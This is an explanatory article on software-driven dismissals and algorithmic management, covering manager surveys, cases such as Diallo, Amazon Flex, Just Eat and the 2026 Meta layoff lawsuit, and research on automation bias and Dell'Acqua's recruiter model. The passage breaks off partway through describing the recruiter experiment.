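# Leaving dismissals and other consequential decisions to automated systems, and what happens to human judgement over time

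## What is being delegated, and how common is it?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, assess, discipline or dismiss workers. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms made it familiar. Their apps give a driver the next job, track the route, collect the customer's rating and may lock the driver out if the rating falls too far. Employers now use related tools to manage ordinary staff in warehouses, call centres, banks and offices. In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl calls this "the automation of management itself", in contrast to the older fear that AI would replace workers on the ground. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) cites Alessio Bertolini of the Oxford Internet Institute, who traces some form of algorithmic management back to the 1990s.

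Much of this software handles small matters, such as who works which shift. Some of it bears on dismissal, promotion and pay, where a mistake can leave someone without a livelihood. People dispute whether the software makes those decisions well, and also how it affects the managers who used to make them and who often remain formally in charge. Critics say these managers gradually stop checking the software's decisions, forget how to judge for themselves, and stop feeling responsible for the outcome. If the critics are right, a company could buy quite accurate software and still end up with nobody who can tell when it is wrong.

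### The steps of a dismissal

People speak of "the decision" to dismiss someone as if it were a single act. It is a chain of steps:

1. Collecting data about the work.
2. Turning the data into a score or an overall judgement.
3. Setting the threshold below which a worker risks dismissal.
4. Selecting the people who will go.
5. Giving reasons.
6. Telling the person.
7. Hearing an appeal.

Software can take over any of these steps without taking over the rest. Most of the managers surveyed for *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) reported using generative AI to support performance evaluation in some way, and one used it to rephrase feedback so that the tone matched the intention. In that case the software works at step five, and a person still does the judging. A warehouse system that logs every movement and ranks the staff works at steps one and two. Both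 employers could truthfully report that they use AI to evaluate workers.

Ruth, an invented worker, picks goods from the shelves of a warehouse with 400 pickers. Her hand scanner records every item but not its weight. For two years she picked about 100 items an hour, but for the past four weeks she has averaged 82 because the shift planner moved her to an aisle of heavy pet food.

Suppose first that her manager, Grant, works alone. He walks the floor and has noticed that Ruth is slow. He has no set figure for how slow is too slow, so he has to decide that himself, probably by comparing her with people he remembers. If he decides to dismiss her, he must explain why to her in person and hear her answer, and she will bring up the pet food. He may not listen. He may have disliked her for years, or overlooked a slower picker on a night shift he never visits. But because he handles every step himself,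 he has several chances to consider the fact that could save her job.

Suppose a program now makes recommendations to Grant. Each Monday it ranks all 400 pickers by items per hour and sends him the lowest 5%, or 20 names, with a draft letter for each. Ruth is fourteenth on the list. Someone at head office who has never met her set the 5% cutoff a year ago. Grant can approve or reject each name. If he walks to the aisle before answering, he is making the same decision as before, with better records. If he approves all 20 letters in ten minutes, he has spent 30 seconds on each person, and his signature adds nothing to the program's output. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means formal approval by a person who has not examined the case.

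Finally, suppose Grant is no longer involved. On Monday morning the program ends Ruth's employment. Her scanner rejects her login, and she gets a message that her productivity was below standard, with a link to an appeal form, which another program may sort. People chose items per hour as the measure and set the 5% figure, but nobody made any choice about Ruth. When a platform does the same to a driver or courier by closing the account they need to get work, it is called deactivation.

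In an automated decision, software determines the outcome without a person weighing the individual case, as in the arrangement without Grant. In decision support, software scores, ranks, summarises or recommends, but a person formally decides, as with the Monday list. The boundary is less firm than these definitions suggest, since 20 approvals in ten minutes count as decision support but have the same effect as an automated decision. Statutes differ in how they define the boundary.

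### Five claims about the manager

Critics make five claims about someone in Grant's position, and some can be true while others are false. For example, a manager might check every name carefully and still feel nothing for the people on the list.

They claim that he will check less, which can happen in several ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a team leader has told Grant about the pet food, and he approves the letter anyway. Complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right. After six months of lists he agreed with, Grant stops walking to the aisles, so he never hears about the pet food. Vigilance decline means that people detect fewer rare events the longer they monitor. Grant means to check every name, but mistakes are rare, and when one comes up late in the session he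 is no longer paying attention. More information on the screen might help with complacency, because Grant lacks that information, but it would do little about automation bias, because he already had the information and set it aside.

They claim that Grant will lose skill. Skill erosion means losing the ability to do a task that software now does, or never developing that ability. Never developing it may matter more in a business with high turnover, because Grant's successor may never have assessed a picker without a list.

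They claim that Grant will feel less responsible, because when Ruth asks who decided, he can point to the program and head office can point to him. They also claim that he will feel less for her, because she appears to him as a row in a table and a generated letter replaces the conversation. And they claim that he will understand less about how the decision was made. A ranking by items per hour is easy to follow, but a score that combines forty measurements is not, so Grant could end up giving Ruth a reason he can't explain.

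Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, summarise an argument by Bader and Kaiser (2019) that algorithmic decision-making can distance people from their own decisions in space, in time, and in their reasoning and understanding. Bader and Kaiser also identify ways people cope other than simply obeying the system, which include putting decisions off, working around the system and manipulating its data. A manager who quietly edits the inputs to protect a good worker is still exercising judgement, but the employer cannot see or correct it.

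Critics often combine these claims into a feedback loop, in which managers who rely on a system get less practice at making judgements and so rely on it more. In the warehouse, Grant would make fewer assessments of his own because he relies on the list, and his judgement, or at least his confidence in it, would weaken. The next time he doubted a name on the list, he would trust the doubt less, approve the letter, and lose another chance to practise. The other losses also increase reliance, because a manager who does not feel accountable has less reason to check the score, and one who cannot follow it is less able to.

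Each step in the loop needs its own evidence. Delegation may not reduce practice if the manager still assesses people for other purposes, such as training or promotion. A manager whose skill has faded may not notice, and then has no particular reason to rely more on the software. Rising reliance alone proves little, because people also rely more on tools that have improved. If the loop is real, reliance should rise even while the software's accuracy stays the same, and rise most among the people who have practised least.

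### The Resume Builder survey

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a widely covered online survey of 1,342 US managers with direct reports, which the careers website launched in June 2025. It found that 65% of the managers used AI at work, and that 94% of those turned to it for decisions about promotions, raises and layoffs. That is 61% of everyone surveyed, or about 820 people. Some press coverage confuses these bases. CBS News' *AI could determine whether you get hired or fired*, for example, gives 94% as the share of managers, not of managers who use AI at work. The later questions went only to the group of about 820, so those percentages also need converting to give shares of everyone surveyed.

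| Answer | Percentage as published | Share of all 1,342 managers |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work | 65% of all managers | 65% |
| Use AI for decisions about their reports | 94% of those using AI at work | 61% |
| Use AI to determine layoffs | 66% of those using it for such decisions | 40% |
| Use AI to determine terminations | 64% of those using it for such decisions | 39% |
| Let AI decide without human input often or all the time | 21% of those using it for such decisions | 13% |
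| Let AI decide without human input sometimes | 24% of those using it for such decisions | 15% |

Roughly one manager in eight said that they often or always let AI decide without human input. The question covered decisions in general, so this does not mean that one in eight lets software dismiss people. The same managers used AI for much milder tasks, with 97% using it to create training materials and 94% to write development plans.

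Resume Builder also has an incentive to publish alarming figures, because they attract press attention that benefits its business. It surveyed people through Pollfish, an online polling platform, and required them to have a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree. Managers who answer online polls may also be more willing than others to use AI, which would push the figures up. All the answers were self-reported, and nobody checked them against what the managers did.

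The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sample. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* points out that the data do not show how the managers were using the tools. A manager who organised notes for a performance review and one who asked ChatGPT whom to lay off could have given the same answer. Nearly all of the managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with an AI recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with deciding "without human input", since a person has to look at a recommendation before disagreeing with it. Employment lawyers writing on the blog Law and the Workplace opened their account with "If a recent survey is to be believed" and read the answers as showing that most of these managers used AI to assist with decisions, which seems a fair reading.

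A second résumé website, ResumeTemplates.com, ran a similar poll in July 2026 and published it as *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026). Of 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees, 59% used AI to help decide layoffs, and 17% often or always let it make a layoff decision with no human review. Only managers who already used AI for decisions about their staff could take part, so the "3 in 5" in the title does not apply to managers in general. If 59% used AI for layoffs and 43% had at least occasionally let it decide one unreviewed, then nearly three-quarters of those who used it for layoffs had let it act alone. This is hard to believe in companies of that size, where a layoff would normally pass through a personnel department. Many respondents probably took "no human review" to mean that they themselves had not changed the result.

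### Better surveys, and smaller numbers

Official bodies have run larger surveys with more careful samples, but their headline figures still range from 10% to 90%, mostly because they count different things.

The highest estimates come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. Managers answered questions about 15 kinds of tool, and a firm counted as a user if it had just one. The definition includes software that only collects data about workers without processing it, so an electronic record of working hours would qualify. The OECD attributes the high rates to this breadth.

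Tools are less common the closer their function is to dismissal. Across the six countries, 23% of managers reported tools that reward good performance and 14% reported tools that sanction poor performance. The United States is the exception, with high rates for every category of tool. Among managers who used such tools, 60% thought the tools improved their own decisions, but 28% saw unclear accountability when a decision turned out wrong and 27% reported being unable to follow the software's logic. Two of the critics' five claims therefore have some support from a minority of managers.

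Surveys of workers give lower figures again. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, arranged by the European Commission's research centre in late 2024 and early 2025. Interviewers asked about monitoring separately from management, and asked whether automatic systems sometimes did a manager's job with little or no human input. Such systems allocated shifts for 24% of workers, allocated tasks for 21%, and ranked 12% against their colleagues.

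One of their questions comes closer to dismissal than anything in the other official surveys. The question was whether the employer's system could automatically cancel or suspend a worker's shifts if the worker's rating fell below a minimum. Across the EU, 7% said yes, with 16% in Spain and 1% in Finland. Workers paid by the hour lose income when a shift is cancelled, and losing enough shifts amounts to losing the job. But the question was about what the system could do, so workers whose shifts had never been cancelled could still answer yes.

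The most recent official figures are in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (29 October 2026) by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, which used survey data from 2024. Among EU employees, 19% reported that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks, and 10% that one determines their working hours. The last figure is less than half the 24% that Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found for shift allocation at about the same time. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. A worker who receives a roster through an app may well say that a device allocates the shifts without believing that a program determined the hours.

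UNI Europa, the European service workers' union federation, reports in *Algorithmic management* that 34% of respondents, most of them in telecommunications and information technology, did not know whether their employer used algorithmic management tools. Workers can easily miss scoring systems that run in the background, so surveys may also undercount the software that matters most for dismissals.

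Online platform work is very different from work in general, so figures for one should not be used to describe the other. According to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters of the online platform workers in a European survey reported constant time tracking, and half reported screen surveillance.

### Personnel departments and unofficial use

Surveys show that personnel departments use AI a good deal in hiring and little in dismissal. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of their departments used AI, as did 60% of those in the largest organisations. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%. Labour and employee relations, which usually handles disputes over discipline and dismissal, was among the areas that used AI least.

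Germany looks similar. Kalff and Simbeck surveyed 410 personnel managers there in February 2025 and interviewed experts, developers and managers. More than a fifth of the survey respondents said their departments used no AI tools. Common uses included workforce planning, screening of applicants, job advertisements and performance evaluation, but respondents saw only limited use of systems that predict how an employee will perform. The managers tended to use AI for a first sorting or a recommendation and leave the final decision to a person. German law may partly explain this, because it gives employee representatives a say over any technology that can monitor performance. Employers elsewhere often face no such check.

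Less reassuringly, 183 of the 410 managers in the German survey reported using AI tools informally, whatever their employer's policy and whether or not the employer supplied a tool. Counting the systems a company has bought will miss a manager who pastes a year of notes into a chatbot and asks for an opinion. This may explain some of the gap between the 39% of departments in the SHRM survey and the 61% of individual managers in the Resume Builder survey, where 53% of the managers using AI named ChatGPT as the tool they relied on most. The Resume Builder percentages are poorly supported, but its broader finding may be right that informal use is more common than employers know.

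None of these surveys counts dismissals, so the share that software decides alone is unknown, though it is probably small outside the platforms. The Monday list arrangement, where software recommends and a manager signs, is certainly more common. No survey has established how long the manager looks at the recommendation before signing.

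## What happened when software decided who lost their work?

The evidence on how software has ended particular people's work comes from court papers, press reports and the workers' own accounts, and its quality varies. The earliest case rests mostly on what one man says happened, and in the latest the employer denies under oath that software chose anyone for dismissal.

### Ibrahim Diallo, 2017

Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, was eight months into a three-year contract when he began losing access to his employer's systems. He described it a year later in a blog post, *The Machine Fired Me*, and iTWire's *Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing* (2018) gives a day-by-day account. In March 2017 his recruiter rang at seven in the morning, alarmed by an email about him. His manager gave no sign that anything was wrong. The next day his key card failed at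 the car park, and a guard let him in. JIRA, his team's task tracker, listed him as "Inactive". His manager tried and failed to restore the account, then asked the support team to do it. On 10 March the supervisor at the gate could not print him a temporary pass because his name appeared in red. His director asked support for an explanation and learned that the company's records listed him as terminated from 1 March. A day later he had lost access to everything except his Linux computer, and at lunchtime two security guards came to escort him out.

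Diallo's managers took three weeks to find the cause. A much larger firm had just bought the company and was moving staff records to a new system. It had laid off Diallo's previous manager, who was working from home during the transition and never entered Diallo's contract renewal. When the recorded end date arrived, the software classed Diallo as a former employee and began issuing orders. He told the BBC, in *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018), that each completed order triggered another. Disabling his card, for example, triggered an email to security about recently dismissed employees, and any later scan of the card raised an alert.

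The managers could read the emails but at first did not know what was sending them, and they could not stop the process. Diallo says nobody could re-enable a card once the system had disabled it, so correcting the contract date would probably not have let him back in. In ABC's *A robot didn't take Ibrahim's job, but it did fire him* (2018), he explains that the company let the system finish firing him and then hired him as a new employee, with a new card and new payroll details. It did not pay him for the three weeks. Some colleagues assumed he had done something wrong, and he took the next job that came up.

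iTWire presented this as a dismissal by AI, which is wrong. An article in The Conversation points out that the software had no model of personnel work and learned nothing from data. It followed fixed rules after a person forgot to do something. The article goes on to argue that real AI might have prevented the mistake, and that seems possible. A system that compared the expired date with Diallo's daily logins could have asked someone whether he had really left. But better software at the start of the chain would not have given his managers a way to stop it later, which is what they lacked. Diallo's own proposal was a big red button marked "stop".

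By Diallo's account, the director knew he still had a job, looked into the problem and was furious when the guards arrived, but she had no control over the outcome. She doesn't fit the critics' picture of a manager whom software has made careless or cold. But Diallo also told ABC that the guards apparently showed his managers the emails "and they agreed", so people who knew the order was a mistake may have gone along with it because it looked official. He was guessing about that conversation, and nobody has published the company's side because he never named it in these accounts.

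### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouse system looks much more like the invented one where Ruth works. In April 2019 Colin Lecher of the technology site The Verge published documents from a dispute at a Baltimore warehouse, in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for "productivity"*. A former worker had complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, that Amazon had fired them for legally protected activity. Amazon's lawyer replied that the worker had missed productivity targets, and that the system tracked each person's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. The system also recorded gaps between scans as "time off task", and long gaps could lead to warnings too.

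Amazon confirmed to Lecher that it had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at that warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. The warehouse employed about 2,500 people, so this was roughly one in nine a year, if staffing was steady. Amazon also told Lecher that supervisors could override the process.

Both statements can be true, because software may generate a termination notice without human input and a supervisor may still be able to cancel it. How much human judgement remained depends on how often supervisors cancelled notices, and neither the letter nor Amazon's statement gives that number. Cancelling 300 of 600 notices would show that supervisors were weighing individual cases. If they cancelled only three of 303, they were approving nearly everything, either because nearly all the notices were justified or because nobody looked.

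The lawyer also had a reason to stress how automatic the system was. If software with no information about a worker's organising made the decision, the company could argue that the dismissal wasn't retaliation. The letter is still good evidence, since a company has little to gain from misdescribing its own system to a federal agency. But the letter describes how the process was supposed to run, and supervisors on the floor may have used the system differently.

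### Amazon Flex

Flex is Amazon's app for drivers who deliver parcels in their own cars. Amazon treats them as contractors, so it can end their work by closing their accounts. Bloomberg (2021) reported that algorithms assigned routes, tracked drivers' performance and closed some of their accounts with little human involvement.

According to Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing on the labour blog OnLabor, the app showed drivers one of four ratings: Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk. It did not show how Amazon calculated the rating, though press reports mention punctuality, how well the driver hid a parcel from the street, and whether the driver followed customers' requests. Traffic, a locked gate or wrong directions could lower a rating even though the driver could not prevent them. Some drivers said it could take months to recover from one unavoidable delay.

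A second automatic check verified drivers' identities. From 2019 Amazon required drivers to upload selfies regularly, to stop several people from sharing one account. Drivers complained on forums that the face-matching software failed after they shaved off a beard, lost weight or took the picture in poor light. One woke up to an email saying that the account was closed because the images "did not meet the requirements", and had to guess which images Amazon meant.

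A removed driver had ten days to appeal and could not work in the meantime. Bajgiran says the appeal went to a bot and usually failed, after which the driver could go to arbitration, typically for a $200 filing fee. Stephane Normandin, a driver who appealed, wrote that the email did not say which standard he had missed, and described a record of early arrivals and completed deliveries. Answering him would have required someone to check his record. Diallo had a manager and a director who knew him and argued for him, but a Flex driver had nobody to do that.

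Two former Amazon employees gave Bloomberg the most damaging evidence. An engineer who helped design Flex said Amazon believed the programme's benefits outweighed the collateral damage. A former manager said the company knew the software would make mistakes and attract bad press, but thought fixing the mistakes was too expensive as long as drivers were easy to replace.

To illustrate that calculation, suppose a proper check of one removal costs $20 and one removal in twenty is a mistake. The company then spends $400 for every good driver it keeps. If finding a replacement costs $100, checking loses money, however badly the driver needed the work. On these invented figures, the company would skip the checks even if its staff could judge the cases well. If the former manager is right, the lack of human review at Flex was a budget decision, which didn't require anyone's judgement to have faded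 first.

Amazon said the drivers' complaints were anecdotal and did not represent most drivers' experience. They are anecdotal, and forum posts come from people with a grievance. Some of those drivers may have been sharing accounts or delivering badly. Bajgiran's claim that only the algorithm knows how it calculates a rating also goes further than the evidence allows, since engineers wrote and tested it. But the complaints match what the two insiders said about the design, which makes them more credible.

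### Couriers removed over a few pounds

In 2023 Worker Info Exchange, a British group that helps platform workers obtain their data, published the cases of 11 couriers whom the food delivery company Just Eat had removed from its app. According to HR magazine's *Just Eat couriers fired by AI, report finds*, the couriers described losing access instantly and with little explanation. When they formally requested the data about their cases, Just Eat pointed to only two or three orders on which a courier had allegedly recorded waiting time falsely. The average overpayment was £1.44. After 7,000 deliveries without trouble, one courier permanently lost their account over two orders for which they had been overpaid £3.45.

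A company can reasonably care about a small fraud, because someone who cheats twice may be cheating more often than the company can detect. But it is hard to tell a cheat from an honest person who pressed the wrong button. A manager would probably start by asking the courier, and would notice that two doubtful entries in 7,000 is a very good record.

A simple rule can count a long record against a courier. Suppose honest couriers make a false entry by accident once in every 2,000 deliveries, and the software removes anyone with two. It would remove about 3% of honest couriers by the time they had made 500 deliveries, and about 86% by the time they had made 7,000. Just Eat's actual rule is not public. It may only look at recent orders, which would avoid this problem, as would dividing the number of errors by the number of deliveries.

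The small sums are well supported because they come from Just Eat's own answers. The evidence that software acted alone is weaker, because the couriers inferred it from the speed of the removal and the lack of explanation. A hurried employee working through a list could also have removed them quickly and without explanation. Dutch courts have examined the same question for drivers removed by Uber.

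The international campaign organisation Human Rights Watch surveyed a larger group of 127 platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap*, its May 2025 report on platform work in the United States. Some had lost an account, and in nearly half of those cases the platform later cleared the worker of wrongdoing.

This is the closest thing to an error rate in any of these cases. It is worrying because even a worker whom the platform clears after three weeks has lost three weeks' income. But only some of the 127 had been through a deactivation, so the figure rests on a small number of people. It may be too low, since some innocent workers will have given up or lost an appeal that nobody read. It may also be too high, if people with a grievance were more willing to answer or if platforms reinstated some drivers because they were short of them. The figure also covers only removals, which are rare compared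 with the times the software leaves a worker alone. A platform that removed 100 of its 10,000 couriers, half of them wrongly, could truthfully say that 99.5% of its couriers had suffered no wrongful removal.

### The Meta layoffs of 2026

The lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, concerns well-paid employees and the most elaborate software in any of these cases, whereas the platform cases concern contractors and fairly simple rules. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, as it became an "A.I.-first" company. The layoffs came on 20 May, though the workers who later sued were to stay on the payroll until at least 22 July. Twenty-six of the people losing their jobs sued anonymously in federal court in California on 13 July, claiming that Meta had used AI to choose whom to cut and had penalised them for taking medical or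 family leave.

Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists the systems that the plaintiffs say Meta used to score, rank and select people:

- Metamate, an internal assistant built on a large language model.
- "Second brain" agents, which employees trained on their own messages and documents.
- A productivity score drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email.
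- Dashboards of AI token use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, so the count shows how much someone uses AI tools.
- AI-assisted tools for performance reviews.

The plaintiffs say that Meta left these systems running while people were on approved leave, and that this lowered their scores. Suppose two engineers each complete 40 pieces of work a month, and one of them spends three months of a six-month period on maternity leave. A system that adds up the work credits her with 120 pieces and her colleague with 240. Dividing by the months each of them worked gives 40 for both. Leaving out that division is an easy mistake, and it is easy to correct if someone who knows about the leave looks at the number.

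Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that Meta did not draw up its layoff list "through the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". ABC7's *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (2026) reports an allegation that fits awkwardly with this claim: one plaintiff says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected. If that happened, the manager may have understood how the scores worked and felt unable to change them. Or the manager may have expected people to hold the leave against the plaintiff, which would be ordinary discrimination and would not require software.

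Meta denies nearly all of this. Linh Doan, a personnel director at the company, said in a court declaration that business leaders made the selections using documented, neutral criteria. The criteria were job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. Doan said that AI made no selection decisions and that leave and disability played no part. Meta also denied using employees' AI usage as a basis for layoffs or performance reviews.

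Both accounts could be partly true. One of Doan's neutral criteria is past performance ratings, and the plaintiffs say that AI tools helped produce performance reviews. If both are right, people chose the names but relied partly on ratings that software had influenced. Under the definitions used here, that would be decision support. A leader could then truthfully swear to having made the decision and still have unknowingly passed on an error in a rating. Whether this happened depends on how Meta produced the ratings, and no court has tested that.

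On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs. The plaintiffs had asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have kept them employed while they pursued their claims in private arbitration. Orrick found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower bar than showing that they would probably win. But the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened", he wrote, and Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, reports that the judge felt bound to take Meta at its word because they had nothing to rebut it with. Orrick did not endorse Meta's account, though. Black (2026), in *'Wave of the Future'*, quotes the order as saying that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, would be needed "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants".

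An arbitrator could later compensate the workers for most of the harms they described, such as lost pay and health insurance, and that counted against an emergency order. Orrick treated four plaintiffs differently because their visas depended on their jobs. They would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes the judge's view that these conditions "likely constitute irreparable harm". Orrick gave Meta until 23 July to explain how and why it had selected those four.

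At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick indicated that the workers were unlikely to win a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have kept them employed during arbitration. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the judge was not persuaded that they would probably succeed and thought arbitration was a better place for the claims. In arbitration, the workers can ask for an independent audit of the layoffs.

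So Orrick has not decided whether software chose anyone. An audit might settle that, but the public may never hear the result, because arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers in other cases, told Wiessner that even someone who proved a system was discriminatory would have no way to tell the other employees.

The number of plaintiffs is also weak evidence of whether Meta targeted people on leave. All 26 had taken protected leave or sought an accommodation for a disability, which is why they sued together. If 5% of Meta's staff had taken such leave, a selection that ignored leave would still have included about 400 of them among the 8,000. A more useful test would compare the share of leave-takers who lost their jobs with the share of everyone else who did. Of the two sides, only Meta could work that out, using its own records.

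### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases became public because something seemed to have gone wrong and someone was able to pursue it. Diallo had a blog and a good story, the Baltimore worker filed a complaint, and the Just Eat couriers had a legal right to their data and a group to help them use it. Fair dismissals by software would not have made the news, and neither would wrongful ones that the worker accepted. The number of known mistakes is therefore very weak evidence of how often software makes them. It is also no evidence of whether a manager working alone would have made fewer, since most people whom a manager dismisses unfairly never reach the press either.

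Measuring the error rate would require reviewing a random sample of an employer's software-led dismissals, including uncontested ones, from the original records. Michigan eventually re-examined thousands of its automated findings of benefit fraud, so this kind of review is possible. No employer in these cases has published anything similar.

The cases are even weaker evidence about how managers change over time. To show that software had worn down someone's judgement, a researcher would need to compare how that person made decisions before it arrived and some years later. Diallo's managers first encountered their system in the week it dismissed him, and a Flex driver may never have had a manager at all. Amazon's warehouse supervisors and Meta's business leaders are much closer to Grant, because they formally kept the power to decide while software supplied at least some of the numbers, if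 the plaintiffs are right about Meta. But the least is known about these people. Amazon has not said how often its supervisors overrode a termination, and Meta has not said what information its leaders saw when they chose.

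## Do people keep checking when software makes the recommendation?

Even if Amazon published how often its warehouse supervisors cancel termination notices, that number wouldn't show how many they should have cancelled. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher knows which recommendations are wrong and can count how many of them people catch. Long before anyone used software to rank staff, psychologists were running experiments on people's attention to machines, often to find out why operators missed things on radar screens and control panels.

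### Watching for rare mistakes

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps, and to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour than during it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites Mackworth's work for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

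Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who was writing about chemical plants and aircraft, argued that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails, but people are bad at watching. It is also odd for a company to install a system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. The computer works too fast and uses too many factors for anyone to follow its calculations, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement the company thought inadequate.

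One traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them write readings in a log. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a manager can click "approve" beside 20 names without considering each one.

Unlike the people in Mackworth's task, Grant in the invented warehouse can work through the Monday list at his own pace, and a name does not disappear if he looks away, so the half-hour limit may not apply to him. But mistakes are rare in his task too. If one name in 50 is a mistake, he will meet one every two or three weeks, after about 49 names that gave him no reason to look closely.

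Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the system failed to flag and to follow wrong recommendations. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

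So an employer shouldn't assume that a manager will check well because he is experienced or was told to in training. The finding about competing tasks matters just as much for Grant, who has a shift to run on Monday morning. But many of the experiments used simulated cockpits and control rooms, where people had seconds to react, and a manager deciding on a dismissal usually has longer.

### How better software could produce worse decisions

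People may also stop checking because checking isn't worth the trouble. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, presents a mathematical model of a recruiter who stops checking for this reason. In the model, improving the software can make the final decisions worse.

In the model, a job candidate is good with probability p and bad otherwise. The software gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores follow its mirror image, a·(1−s)^(a−1). The number a measures the software's precision. When a = 1, both densities are flat, so the score carries no information. As a rises above 1, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores cluster near 0.

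The recruiter sees the score and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability P that the candidate is good:

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one is worth 0. Examining the application properly reduces that value by C, which is between 0 and ½. In the model, examining always reveals the truth, so it is worth 1−C. If she doesn't examine the application, she chooses the more likely answer, which is correct with probability P or 1−P, whichever is larger. Examining is therefore worthwhile only when P is between C and 1−C. Outside that range, she is already confident enough to follow the software.

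Suppose half the candidates are good (p = 0.5) and examining an application costs a fifth of the value of a correct decision (C = 0.2). She then examines an application only when P is between 20% and 80%. When a = 2, the formula reduces to P = s and every score is equally common, so she examines the 60% of applications that score between 0.2 and 0.8. She follows the software on the other 40%, where it is wrong a tenth of the time on average, so 4% of all her decisions are wrong and her accuracy is 96%.

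| Precision of the software (a) | Accuracy of the software alone | Applications she examines | Accuracy of the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

As the value of a rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the software gets much better, but the final decisions get worse because the recruiter stops examining about half of the applications. Above 2.5, the software becomes accurate enough to make up for the missing checks, and the final decisions improve again.

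In these figures, the recruiter avoids more than half of the examining work, and accuracy falls by less than three percentage points. She has made a sensible trade, and her employer might agree, but the people she judges might not, because the share of wrong decisions has tripled from 1.4% to 4.3%.

Dell'Acqua also proves that a recruiter who underrates the software makes more accurate decisions, because she examines applications she would otherwise have let through. In the model, examining an application can only help.

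Both results depend on the assumption that examining an application always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple and expects the same tension to survive in a more realistic version. Whether it does depends on how accurate the examination is. Suppose the recruiter examines the same applications as before but reaches the right answer only 72% of the time, about as often as recruiters without AI did in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Her final accuracy at the five levels of precision becomes 73%, 79%, 85%, 89% and 97%, so the dip disappears. The software is always at least 80% accurate on the applications she skips, so skipping them now improves her results.

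Better software can therefore lead to worse decisions only if the person would have done better than the software on the cases they no longer examine. Grant might have done better in Ruth's case, because he would learn about the pet food if he walked to her aisle. A recruiter who has only a thin file, which the software has also processed, probably wouldn't.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

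Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each had an hour to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' skills, so each candidate had a real mathematics score and every decision had a right answer.

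He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups. One worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that always gave the correct answer. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was, and described the perfect one as right in more than 99% of cases. Everyone did the first four applications without AI, and the groups with AI then practised with it on eight more. After each of these 12, all the recruiters learned whether they had been right. Only the last 32 applications counted, and he gave no feedback on those. He excluded 19 people who failed an attention check.

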